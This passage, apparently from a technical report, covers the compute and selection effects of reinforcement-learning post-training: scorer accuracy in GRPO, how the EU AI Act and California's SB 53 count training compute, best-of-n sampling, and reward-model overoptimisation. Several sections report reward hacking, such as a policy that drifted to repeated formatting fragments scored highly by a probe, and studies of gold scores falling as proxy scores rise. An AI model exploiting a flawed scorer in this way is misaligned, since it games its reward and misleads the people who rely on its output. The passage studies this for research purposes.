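A more accurate scorer changes which answers training favours, but doesn't necessarily make the individual advantages larger. Suppose half the answers in a group are right and a checker mislabels 20% of all answers at random. On average, half the rewards are still 1 and half are 0, so GRPO still gives every answer an advantage of +1 or −1, and the update takes the same compute. But a right answer now receives +1 only 80% of the time and −1 otherwise, so its average advantage falls from +1 to +0.6, and selection for correctness is 40% weaker.

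Taking the majority of three independent judgements would reduce the error rate from 20% to about 10% and raise the average advantage to 0.79, but would take three times the scoring compute. If the three judgements make the same errors, the extra compute brings no improvement. Shared errors are also more dangerous than random ones, because every update pushes the policy further towards outputs the judge wrongly scores highly.

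In Wang and colleagues' all-pairs ranking, the strength of the training signal does not depend on the judge's accuracy. If the comparisons are consistent, each win count from zero to seven occurs exactly once among the eight rollouts, however similar they are in quality. The best-ranked rollout therefore always has an advantage of +1.53, leaving aside a separate reward for correct formatting. A judge that ranked the rollouts at random would produce the same set of advantages but assign them regardless of quality.

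*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even a perfectly accurate reward model can make training slow if its rewards vary little across the policy's answers. How much they vary also depends on the policy, so a reward model can work well for one policy and badly for another.

Xie and colleagues suggest this may explain a surprising result from a policy they trained with a probe on an 8-billion-parameter model. In tests on fixed answers, this type of probe agreed best with the labels from GPT-4o, the OpenAI model used as the standard, but it produced the worst of the three policies compared here.

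| Scorer | Agreement on fixed answers (macro-F1) | Mean reward at step 800 | Spread within groups | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B probe | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.032 | 0.643 |
| 8B probe | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.0005 | 0.506 |
| 8B judge | 0.609 | 0.706 | 0.102 | 0.594 |

Macro-F1 is an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to criteria met and criteria missed. The spread is the standard deviation of rewards within a group, averaged over eight groups per scorer. The 8-billion-parameter probe gave every answer in its eight groups a reward above 0.95, which Xie and colleagues say left GRPO little basis for ranking them.

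That explanation is incomplete, because standard GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, so a reward spread of 0.0005 can produce advantages as large as a spread of 0.1. The updates may have been just as strong but driven by meaningless differences. Training may also have pushed the policy hard, earlier on, towards answers that only the probe scored highly. One of that policy's answers consisted partly of repeated formatting fragments and scored zero with GPT-4o.

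The rewards come from step 800, when the damage could already have happened, so they can't show which explanation is right. The KL divergence from the reference model over the course of the run would help. A small divergence would suggest that the probe had barely changed the policy, and a large one would suggest that the probe had moved the policy in the wrong direction.

### Training the scorer

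The compute used to run a scorer grows with every rollout, whereas developers train the scorer once and can reuse it in later runs. A compute total, including one calculated for a law such as the EU AI Act, is easier to interpret if it lists scorer training and scorer inference separately.

Xie and colleagues' 1.7-billion-parameter probe was cheap to train because it needed just 3,766 labels from GPT-4o, which cost about $2.43, and only the small classifier was trained. By step 800, the probe had checked about 192,000 criteria, some 50 times as many as it had learned from. For InstructGPT, by contrast, training the reward model may have taken more compute than running it, even excluding pretraining.

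Training a judge that writes its reasoning can be a full post-training project. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on 1.25 million examples for 19.2 hours, then ran reinforcement learning for 15.6 hours. In the second stage, the judge was the policy and its judgements were the rollouts. A simple rule scored each judgement by checking whether it gave the highest score to the answer already known to be best.

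A judge can pass such a check with bad reasoning, so some developers also score its reasoning. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that uses human critiques to do this. The method lengthened each training step from 156 to 289 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter judge, and from 655 to 874 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter one. Running the scoring alongside the rollouts reduced the longer times to 196 and 766 seconds.

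## The EU AI Act: which computation the law counts

How training compute is counted can affect a provider's legal duties under the EU AI Act. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities", and the Act therefore treats it as having systemic risk, if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations in total. The provider, the company that puts the model on the market, must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. Providers can contest the classification, and the Commission can designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

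The threshold has not changed since the Act became law in 2024. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the Commission's copy of the text as of 27 July 2026, still gives 10²⁵. That copy includes the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments published by the Council of the European Union (2026), which changes Articles 50 and 56 but leaves Articles 51 to 55 unchanged. The Commission can revise the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to a new figure, although experts and EU governments had asked for one. The figure appears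 not to have changed by early December 2026.

The Act gives little detail on what belongs in the total. Recital 111, part of its preamble, includes activities intended to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, but doesn't mention reinforcement learning. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (July 2025) gives more detail. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026.

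### What the Commission includes and leaves out

As a general rule, the European Commission wants providers to include all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to a model's capabilities. Weight updates qualify. So do the forward passes that generate training data, including data the provider discards, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the top ten, it should count the compute for all 100, because it needed all of them to get those ten.

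The annex doesn't name rollouts, but its rule for generated data seems to cover them, because a rollout is text that a model generates and then trains on, and developers of closed models rarely publish it. Degenerate groups and filtered-out rollouts would count for the same reason as the 90 rejected samples. In the earlier example, a 10-billion-parameter policy generates 8 million tokens and its trainer discards three quarters of them. Sampling takes 1.6 × 10¹⁷ operations and the update takes 1.2 × 10¹⁷, so the provider should report 2.8 × 10¹⁷.

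The Commission also lists examples of compute that providers need not include:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
- experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them;
- training a parent model for distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs;
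- training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions;
- recomputing activations to save memory.

The backward pass uses activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. To save memory, training software can delete them and recompute them later, which adds at most 2N operations per token to the usual 6N. Under the guidelines, this recomputation is not counted, so the count stays at 6N.

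Under the exemption for public data, two developers can generate identical examples but have different compute totals because only one of them published the results. The Commission exempts this compute because public synthetic data may be impossible to tell apart from other public data. The amount exempted can be large, since generating data for Olmo 3 used about as much energy as all its final training runs. The exemption for experiments is probably larger still, as it would cover much of the development work that took 82% of the Olmo 3 project's GPU-hours.

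Under these rules, DeepSeek-R1's total falls between the ones that DeepSeek's published hours suggest. V3's pretraining counts because R1 started from V3's weights. Creating R1's fine-tuning examples also counts, as long as DeepSeek kept them private. R1-Zero's training probably doesn't count, because R1 learned from some of R1-Zero's answers, which makes R1-Zero a parent model in distillation. Excluding it would leave 46,000 of the 147,000 H800-hours that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero, R1 and their data. The choice of what to count has no legal effect here, since pretraining V3 took only 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations and R1 is far below the threshold under any of these rules.

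For models without systemic risk, the Commission uses a narrower definition, counting only compute that contributes directly to weight updates. It applies this definition to a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, above which a model that generates text normally counts as general-purpose. It's debatable whether generating a rollout contributes "directly" to an update, so the same model could have two official totals.

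### Running a reward model on rollouts

The guidelines exempt the compute used to train reward models but don't specify whether the compute used to run them counts. The argument for counting it is that the general rule covers compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and reward scores determine how the weights are updated. The exemption covers only the training of auxiliary models, and the Commission could easily have added their use. The 100-sample example also supports counting it, because a provider must score all 100 samples to find the top ten.

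On the other hand, the Commission describes its list as examples that may change, so closely related computations might belong on it. Its rule for synthetic data covers the forward passes that generate the data, and a reward model doesn't generate data. The 100-sample example mentions only generation, although some scoring must have happened. It also seems odd to ignore a reward model's training but count every use of it.

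Counting the compute used to score rollouts looks like the better reading. The general rule applies to whatever the Commission hasn't exempted, and it makes sense to treat training a reward model differently from using it, because a developer can train the model once and use it for many policies, whereas scoring a rollout contributes to only one. But a provider could plausibly argue for leaving scoring out.

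The two readings give the same total when a rule check assigns the rewards, but very different totals when a large judge assigns them. The table uses recipes from earlier sections, assuming that every rollout is used once and that all models are the same size as the policy.

| Recipe | All operations per token | Counted, with scoring | Counted, without scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with a rule check | 8N | 8N | 8N |
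| PPO with four models | 20N | 14N | 10N |
| GRPO, judge giving four judgements | 32N | 32N | 8N |

Both PPO totals omit the compute for training the value model, which the Commission explicitly exempts. The lower total also omits the compute for running the reward and value models. The guidelines don't mention the reference model, but both totals include it because it affects every update through the KL penalty.

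Suppose a provider spends 7 × 10²⁴ operations on pretraining and 10²⁴ on reinforcement-learning updates, using the judge in the last row. Sampling adds about 0.3 × 10²⁴, for a total of 8.3 × 10²⁴. Scoring takes another 4 × 10²⁴, which would raise the total to 12.3 × 10²⁴, so the model exceeds the threshold only if scoring counts.

### The expert framework for the Joint Research Centre

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose a different test in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. They belonged to a pool of outside experts whose advice the Commission considered when writing the guidelines. Under their test, a doubtful computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or if it creates model-specific inputs that depend on the model's current state. The test is meant to separate work that serves one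 model from work that other developers could reuse, such as building a standard dataset.

Erben and colleagues' main example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, it used its neural network to search through possible continuations. The network then trained to predict the better choices the search found. Choosing a move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and training on it took about 10¹¹. The ratio is 540, which is closer to three orders of magnitude than to the two they describe. On these figures, a total that included only weight updates would leave out 99.8% of the computation.

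The search counts under their test because its results depended on the network's ability at that moment and would lose much of their value for training a different network. Rollouts count for the same reason. In AlphaGo Zero, generating experience also took nearly all the operations, as well as the time. For a language model that trains once on every token it samples, sampling takes only a third as many operations as the update. AlphaGo Zero's ratio was much higher because it evaluated many possible future positions for each move it played.

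The second example, preference tuning, gives the opposite result. The Allen Institute for AI trained its 405-billion-parameter Tülu model with DPO, which it also used for Olmo 3. Tülu's starting version and other models answered a set of prompts, and a strong model such as GPT-4o rated the answers. The developers grouped the answers into pairs, used the frozen starting model to calculate the probability of each answer, and then updated Tülu's weights.

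Erben and colleagues leave out the computation for the prompts, answers, ratings and pairs, because another developer could train on them. They count the computation for the starting model's probabilities, which would be useless for any other model, and for the gradient updates. The counted computation is 8 × 405 billion parameters × 150 million tokens, or about 5 × 10²⁰ operations. Tülu's earlier training took about 80,000 times as many operations.

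The line between reusable and model-specific data is less clear than these examples suggest. Tülu's starting version generated some of the answers, so those answers depended on the state of the model. They don't count because the developers could generate them all before training began. If the developers had updated the weights after every batch and generated the next answers with the new version, the same kind of forward pass would have counted. A developer can also save ordinary rollouts and train another model on them, though the rollouts may suit that model less well.

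They exclude the ratings of Tülu's answers but recommend elsewhere that developers count the compute used to run a frozen preference model. The two positions are compatible if scores count for fresh rollouts but not for reusable answers. On that reading, the compute used to run a reward model during reinforcement learning belongs in the total.

| Computation | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
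|---|---|---|
| Sampling rollouts during reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Running a reward model on those rollouts | Unclear, probably counts | Probably counts |
| Generating private answers before training | Counts | Does not count |
| Rating those answers | Unclear | Does not count |
| Training a reward model beforehand | Need not count | Does not count |
| Training a value model alongside the policy | Need not count | Probably counts |

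The last row is based on Erben and colleagues' recommendation for generative adversarial networks, in which two networks train against each other. They would count the training of both, because each depends on the other's current state. The policy and value model in PPO depend on each other in a similar way, so by this reasoning the value model's update should count too. That adds 6N to the total for the PPO recipe above.

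The sharpest disagreement is over private synthetic data, where the Commission's position is closer to the law. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that recital 111 lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. They object that such data resembles human-written text and that an auditor may be unable to tell which model produced it. That is a good argument about auditing, but a provider normally knows what it generated on its own processors.

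Erben and colleagues also propose letting providers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together take less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. Rollouts, scoring and updates together would fall under that limit for both InstructGPT and Olmo 3. Erben and colleagues treat DeepSeek-R1 as a sign that post-training's share may be growing, citing Erdil's estimate to say that about 20% of its compute went on post-training. The hours DeepSeek published show a much smaller share. The Commission did not adopt the 20% exemption.

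### Counting from hardware or from architecture

Providers can estimate a total in either of two ways. The hardware-based method multiplies four numbers:

operations = processors × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

In one of the European Commission's worked examples, a language model trained for 370,000 GPU-hours on H100s. At a peak of 989 × 10¹² operations per second per GPU and 50% utilisation, the training used about 6.5 × 10²³ operations.

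The architecture-based method multiplies the operations in a full pass, forward and backward, by the number of passes. For large dense language models, the Commission accepts the approximation of six operations per parameter per training token. That works for pretraining, but generating rollouts takes only forward passes. A provider that put only the trainer's token count into the formula would leave out this computation. It has to add two operations per parameter for every token the policy generated, including discarded tokens.

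The shortcut also undercounts long rollouts because it leaves out attention, which can add more than half to their operations. The Commission says the shortcut suits a dense model if its parameters greatly outnumber a twelfth of the tokens in its context, a test that practically every language model passes. The Commission seems to have misstated the condition, because the scaling-law paper it cites compares context length with the model's width, which is far smaller than its parameter count. Leaving out attention made little difference in the pretraining of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, where most texts were about 8,000 tokens long. Erben and colleagues compare the shortcut's 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation.

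Whichever method it chooses, a provider must believe its estimate is accurate to within 30% and must document its assumptions. With a reported total of 8 × 10²⁴, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 × 10²⁴ to 10.4 × 10²⁴, a range that includes the threshold. Erben and colleagues compared 23 pairs of estimates and found that the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommended that providers report both estimates, although the Commission requires only one, and use the geometric mean, which would typically be about 18% above the lower estimate.

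For a model like Olmo 3, omitting reinforcement learning entirely would cause an error far below the 30% the guidelines allow, because that stage took about 0.4% of the model's operations, including sampling. The margin does not give the same protection when a provider uses the hardware-based method with the wrong utilisation. Olmo 3's generator ran for 68,500 GPU-hours. At the 50% utilisation in the Commission's examples, that would be 1.2 × 10²³ operations, about 100 times the estimate from tokens.

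The error is large enough to change a model's legal status if generation takes up more of the hardware. Suppose pretraining takes 6 × 10²⁴ operations at 40% utilisation, or about 4.2 million H100-hours, and the generator then runs for as long at 1% utilisation.

| Utilisation assumed for the generator | Pretraining | Generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, the true figure | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 0.15 × 10²⁴ | 6.15 × 10²⁴ |
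| 40%, as in pretraining | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 6.0 × 10²⁴ | 12.0 × 10²⁴ |

A provider can avoid this mistake within the guidelines. They define utilisation as the average that the hardware achieved while in use, and they let providers calculate separate periods and add them up. A provider can likewise calculate the generator and the trainer separately and add the results. It needs to choose the right measurement, because monitoring software often uses "GPU utilisation" for the fraction of time in which a processor is doing any work. A generator can be close to 100% on that measure while running at 1% of its peak arithmetic rate.

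Outsiders are more likely to get this wrong than providers, who have their own logs and a reason to avoid overcounting. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators treat a large gap between the two methods as a possible sign of undercounting. With heavy reinforcement learning, the gap might exist only because someone assumed pretraining utilisation for a generator. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less about a developer's techniques, though they note that it can't separate different jobs running on the same processor.

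### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) became law in September 2025. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" the developer applies to an earlier foundation model.

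| | EU rules | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| Operations | Floating-point | Integer or floating-point |
| Reinforcement learning | Covered by the general rule | Named in the definition |
| Discarded samples | Count if the data are private | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Need not count | Not mentioned |
| Error margin | 30% | Not mentioned |

SB 53 covers reinforcement learning more explicitly than the EU rules do, but is less specific about what reinforcement learning includes. Its definition covers computing "for" that stage, which in ordinary language would include generating and scoring rollouts, since neither has any other purpose in the run. It might also include training a reward model, which the Commission exempts. A developer could respond that the threshold concerns operations used to train the model and that only gradient updates do so, and the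 definition doesn't settle the question.

It is less clear whether California's SB 53 counts the compute used to generate data before fine-tuning. The Commission explicitly includes this compute when the data are private, but in California a developer could describe it as preparation for fine-tuning rather than part of it. SB 53 also counts integer operations, which could matter because some systems generate text with weights and activations stored as integers to save time. The EU threshold is in floating-point operations, and the Commission's instruction to count every operation equally refers only to differences in floating-point precision.

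Anthropic stated that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations, which is also SB 53's threshold. Whether the company counted rollouts could therefore matter legally for a model just below that threshold. It would matter less in Europe, because such a model is already at almost ten times the EU threshold.

### Predicting capability

Both laws use compute to identify powerful models early. Erben and colleagues recommend it because developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it to some extent, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. They also warn that the link between compute and capability is weaker for post-training. Preference tuning raised Tülu's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2 with about 1/80,000 of the compute used in the earlier training. Total compute still helps predict performance across many tasks, but it is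 unreliable for any particular task.

For that purpose, it makes sense to count rollouts the trainer never uses. A developer that generates 100 answers and keeps ten probably gets better training data than one that generates only ten. A broad definition also makes it harder to keep a model under the threshold by moving computation from updates into sampling. Some of the exemptions are reasonable for the same reason. For example, repeating a calculation to save memory adds operations without making the model more capable.

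Selection pressure depends on factors that a compute count under these rules doesn't need to include. If a developer replaced its reward model with one of the same size that ranked answers in the opposite order, the count would stay the same, but training would push the policy in the opposite direction. The same is true of the Commission's example. A developer that keeps the ten highest-scoring samples out of 100 reports the same generation compute as one that keeps ten at random, although only the first applies any selection pressure.

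## Best-of-n sampling: selection without any weight update

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt with a language model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The model's weights never change, so a total that included only gradient updates would count its compute as zero. For each prompt, sampling 16 answers of 1,000 tokens each from a 10-billion-parameter policy takes 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations, and scoring them with a reward model of the same size takes another 3.2 × 10¹⁴.

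### Selection as a covariance

Suppose a selection method multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight w, then divides by the average weight E[w] so that the probabilities still add up to one. Let z be any trait of an answer that a number can express, such as its length, or 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The average of z after selection is E[wz] ÷ E[w], where E is an average over the original distribution. The change is therefore:

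change in average z = E[wz] ÷ E[w] − E[z]

= (E[wz] − E[w] × E[z]) ÷ E[w] = Cov(w, z) ÷ E[w]

The covariance Cov(w, z) is positive if answers with above-average weights tend to have above-average values of z. Selection then raises the average value of the trait, whether or not the scorer was meant to reward it.

Suppose a model gives four answers with equal probability, and a system draws two at random (possibly the same one twice) and keeps the better. The system returns the best answer with probability 7/16, 1.75 times the original 1/4. The table gives two possible sets of lengths for the four answers.

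| Answer, by score | Weight w | Length in case A | Length in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0.25 | 100 | 300 |
| Third | 0.75 | 300 | 100 |
| Second | 1.25 | 200 | 400 |
| Highest | 1.75 | 400 | 200 |
| Average before selection | 1 | 250 | 250 |
| Average after selection | | 300 | 250 |

The covariance between weight and length is 50 in case A and zero in case B, which matches the change in average length. Compute, scores and weights are the same in both cases. If all four answers had the same score, every weight would be 1 and selection would change nothing.

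The formula comes from evolutionary biology. George Price derived it in *Selection and Covariance* (1970) for the frequency of a gene, with an individual's number of offspring as the weight. Price noted that it also covers selection outside genetics. If students with higher IQs are more likely to pass a course, the formula gives the difference in average IQ between those who start and those who finish, even though no student's IQ has changed. Best-of-n similarly changes the average by selecting among answers, while each answer stays the same.

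The full Price equation has another term, E[wΔz] ÷ E[w], for changes in the items themselves, such as differences between parents and their offspring. In *Price's equation made clear*, Gardner (2020) argues that the covariance term provides a general definition of selection, and stresses that the equation is an identity. It splits a change into its parts after the fact, but predicting the change requires a model of where the weights come from.

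### How far best-of-n moves the distribution

The covariance measures selection on one trait. Researchers usually measure how far the whole distribution has moved with KL divergence, the average of ln(new probability ÷ old probability) over answers drawn from the new distribution. Its unit is the nat because the logarithm is natural. At a divergence of one nat, a typical selected answer is about 2.7 times as probable as before.

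For best-of-n, the usual formula is KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n. In the derivation, all possible answers are ranked by score, and u is an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single random answer is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the best of n has density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The divergence is therefore the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u under that density. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

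| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Average score of the chosen answer, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.8 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 2.3 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.8 |

The last column assumes that scores follow a normal distribution. Going from 16 to 256 answers takes sixteen times the compute, but moves the output distribution only about two and a half times as far and raises the average score by about 60%. Each further doubling of n adds at most about 0.7 nats to that distance.

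Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had treated as exact for years, is an upper bound. The derivation above treats percentiles as continuous, which is exact only in the limit where every answer has negligible probability and no two answers tie. In the four-answer example, the formula gives 0.193 nats for n = 2, but the true value is 0.174.

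If no answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. When δ is one in a million, this bound is less than 0.001 nats for n = 16 and about 0.13 nats for n = 256. The formula is therefore a good approximation for long, varied answers, but it can fail badly when there are few possible answers. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses between two equally likely answers. At most, the system can return the better answer every time, so the divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing with n.

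Rule checks create a similar limit because they give every correct answer the same score. If a quarter of a model's answers are correct and the system picks at random among the correct ones it finds, the divergence is 1.32 nats for n = 16, compared with 1.84 by the formula. For n = 256 it is 1.39, its maximum, so sixteen times the compute adds only 0.07 nats.

### When the score is a poor guide

The expected reward-model score always rises with n, but the quality of the answers may not. Strong selection on this score also favours answers whose scores are too high. Overoptimisation occurs when further selection raises the score but lowers real quality.

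Gao, Schulman and Hilton ran the founding experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Measuring real quality at each level of selection would have required many human judgements, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT work in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, used 90,000 to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, either by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning with PPO, and tracked the gold score.

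In both methods the gold score rose at first and later fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d)

The coefficient α sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. Each method has its own pair of coefficients. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α ÷ (2β). With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak would come at 6.25 nats, or about 1,400 answers per prompt, and using compute to sample more answers would lower the gold score. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more selection before the gold score fell.

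Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and the curve then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats). They doubt that the reinforcement-learning curve holds close to the starting point, because its slope at zero is infinite.

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in gold score, and also for the same amount of overoptimisation. Without a KL penalty, the divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, whereas in best-of-n it grows with the logarithm of n.

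Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence shouldn't be used to compare how much different methods optimise. Some changes to a policy add to the divergence but are unrelated to the reward. For example, if a policy starts opening every answer with a greeting it previously used once in a thousand answers, and nothing else changes, its divergence from the original policy is 6.9 nats. That is more than best-of-1,000 sampling produces, yet quality has not improved. Conversely, a well-aimed change can alter behaviour considerably while adding little divergence. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at equal proxy scores instead, the results were more alike, and reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

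Best-of-n is efficient in KL because it is close to the theoretical optimum. For a given divergence, the policy with the highest expected reward is an exponential tilt, which multiplies each answer's probability by e raised to a multiple of its reward. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a variant of best-of-n with a random number of samples comes within 0.007 nats of that optimum. If a reinforcement-learning run needs several more nats to reach the same proxy score, the extra divergence comes from changes that weren't needed to reach that score.

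### What later work confirmed and revised

Later experiments have largely confirmed the shape of these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods when quality is measured by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated the best-of-n test with up to 405 answers and three kinds of reward model. The standard kind gave its chosen answers the highest proxy scores, but those answers had the lowest gold scores. The 2026 paper still treats the KL formula as exact, which probably matters little for free-form answers.

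Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the results depend on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, gold scores are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a proxy learns from M comparisons, of which a fraction p bear on any given prompt. With a divergence of K nats, the gain in gold score is at most:

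σ × √(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM))

Without the data limit, this allows a gain of 1.92 standard deviations for best-of-16 and 3.02 for best-of-256. With a perfect scorer, best-of-n would gain 1.8 and 2.8, more than 90% of the possible gain for its divergence. The data limit applies once n exceeds a few times pM. Beyond that, sampling more answers can still move the distribution, but the comparisons contain too little information to make the extra movement worthwhile.

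Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per prompt. As they raised the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, the highest gold score grew about as slowly as the rule predicts. For the smallest proxy, the predicted √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, ln M explained 99.0%, and M only 57%. The results show that more data raises the score very slowly, but they barely distinguish between the two logarithmic forms.

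Exponential tilting, which the paper describes as an idealised form of reinforcement learning, gave the same pattern. This result came from reweighting the 8,192 sampled answers, not from training a policy, so it doesn't overturn the finding that PPO uses up KL divergence very differently from best-of-n.

### How many samples one trained answer is worth

A developer who wants better answers can draw more samples from the existing model or train it once with reinforcement learning. Comparing the two options by accuracy avoids the problems of comparing them by KL. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) defines an exchange rate as the smallest n at which best-of-n from the original model is as accurate as one sample from the trained model. The paper measures this rate for image generation, using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a public version trained with a form of GRPO. The test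 used 398 new prompts, such as a request for one object to the left of another, and counted an image as correct only if two automatic judges accepted it.

| Images per prompt | Who chooses | Correct images |
|---|---|---|
| 1, original model | nobody | 41.2% |
| 16, original model | PickScore, a preference model | 46.5% |
| 16, original model | A vision-language model | 58.8% |
| 16, original model | A perfect picker | 75.6% |
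| 1, trained model | nobody | 68.0% |

A perfect picker, which always finds a correct image if there is one, needs 7.5 images to match one image from the trained model. When the vision-language model chose, even 32 images were not enough. All three pickers chose from the same 16 images per prompt, but the gain in correct images ranged from 5 to 34 points. This gain is Cov(w, z) ÷ E[w], where z is correctness.

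The measured gap between best-of-16 and the trained model also depended on the judge. On one set of images, best-of-16 with the vision-language picker was 5.5 points behind when people judged, 10.8 points behind with an automatic judge similar to the training reward, and half a point ahead with one similar to the picker. A second check by people gave a gap of 6.5 points.

The results behind the average differed sharply by type of prompt. On the four fifths of prompts that didn't specify a position, a person found a correct image within about three of the original model's images as often as the trained model produced a correct one in a single try. On the position prompts, a person found a correct image among eight from the original model for only 52% of prompts, whereas a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. People viewed the original model's images one after another, which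 may have favoured that model, but the gap on position prompts appeared in every human check.

The trained model also solved 20 prompts that the original failed in 128 tries, while the original solved three that the trained model failed. With 1,024 tries, the original model solved ten of the 20. Training therefore made some very rare successes common, and for the other ten prompts, even 1,024 samples from the original model could not replace it.

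Whether best-of-n takes less compute than reinforcement learning depends on how often people use the model. Bhatnagar calculates that best-of-16 takes 16.4 times as much GPU time per prompt as generating one image with the trained model. At that rate, the trained model saves enough GPU time to offset 1,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning after about 134,000 prompts. This model's training reportedly took about 2,000 GPU-hours, which would take about 267,000 prompts to offset.

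For language models, the number of samples needed to match one answer from a trained model also varies widely. In *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved 19% of problems in one try, 39% within four and 47% within eight. After GRPO it solved 43% in one try. With a perfect checker, five or six answers from the original model would therefore match one from the trained model.

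*AuXSpec* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications for programs. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved 85.7% of problems within 256 tries. Afterwards, it solved 88.2% within eight tries, which is 32 times fewer.

How these gaps change with more tries helps show whether training adds abilities or only makes existing ones easier to reach. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on factual questions and found that the advantage of trained models shrank as the number of tries approached 256. It concludes that reinforcement learning mostly makes knowledge the model already has easier to retrieve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as an exponential tilt over a set of problem-solving strategies. It proves that, once strategies specialise, any update that raises one-try success must lower success on some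 prompt.

The experiments fit a weak version of that claim. In Bhatnagar's test and in *AuXSpec*, the original model solved a few problems that the trained model didn't, but the trained model solved many more that the original didn't. The original models didn't overtake the trained ones within 32 tries in the Qwen3 and image tests, or within 256 in *AuXSpec*, though they still could with more tries.

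### Fine-tuning on the chosen answers

A developer can avoid generating n answers to every prompt by fine-tuning the model on the answers that best-of-n chose, as Meta did for its Llama 2 models. If the developer trains on one of every 16 answers, and uses it only once, sampling takes 84% of the operations and the update takes 16%. With a reward model of equal size, sampling and scoring together take 91%. The common claim about where the compute goes therefore holds here for operations too. The European Commission's rule would count the compute for the 15 discarded answers if the data stayed private.

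*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that one round of fine-tuning on best-of-n answers can make a model only as good as best-of-n from the starting model. Repeating the process changes how far the model moves for a given amount of compute. Suppose fine-tuning copies the best-of-n distribution perfectly. The chance that one answer from the new model falls below percentile u of the original scores is then uⁿ. If the system again takes the best of n, the chance becomes (uⁿ)ⁿ, the same as for best-of-n² from the original model.

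| Rounds of best-of-16 and fine-tuning | Answers sampled per prompt, in total | Equivalent n without training | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.84 |
| 2 | 32 | 256 | 4.55 |
| 3 | 48 | 4,096 | 7.32 |

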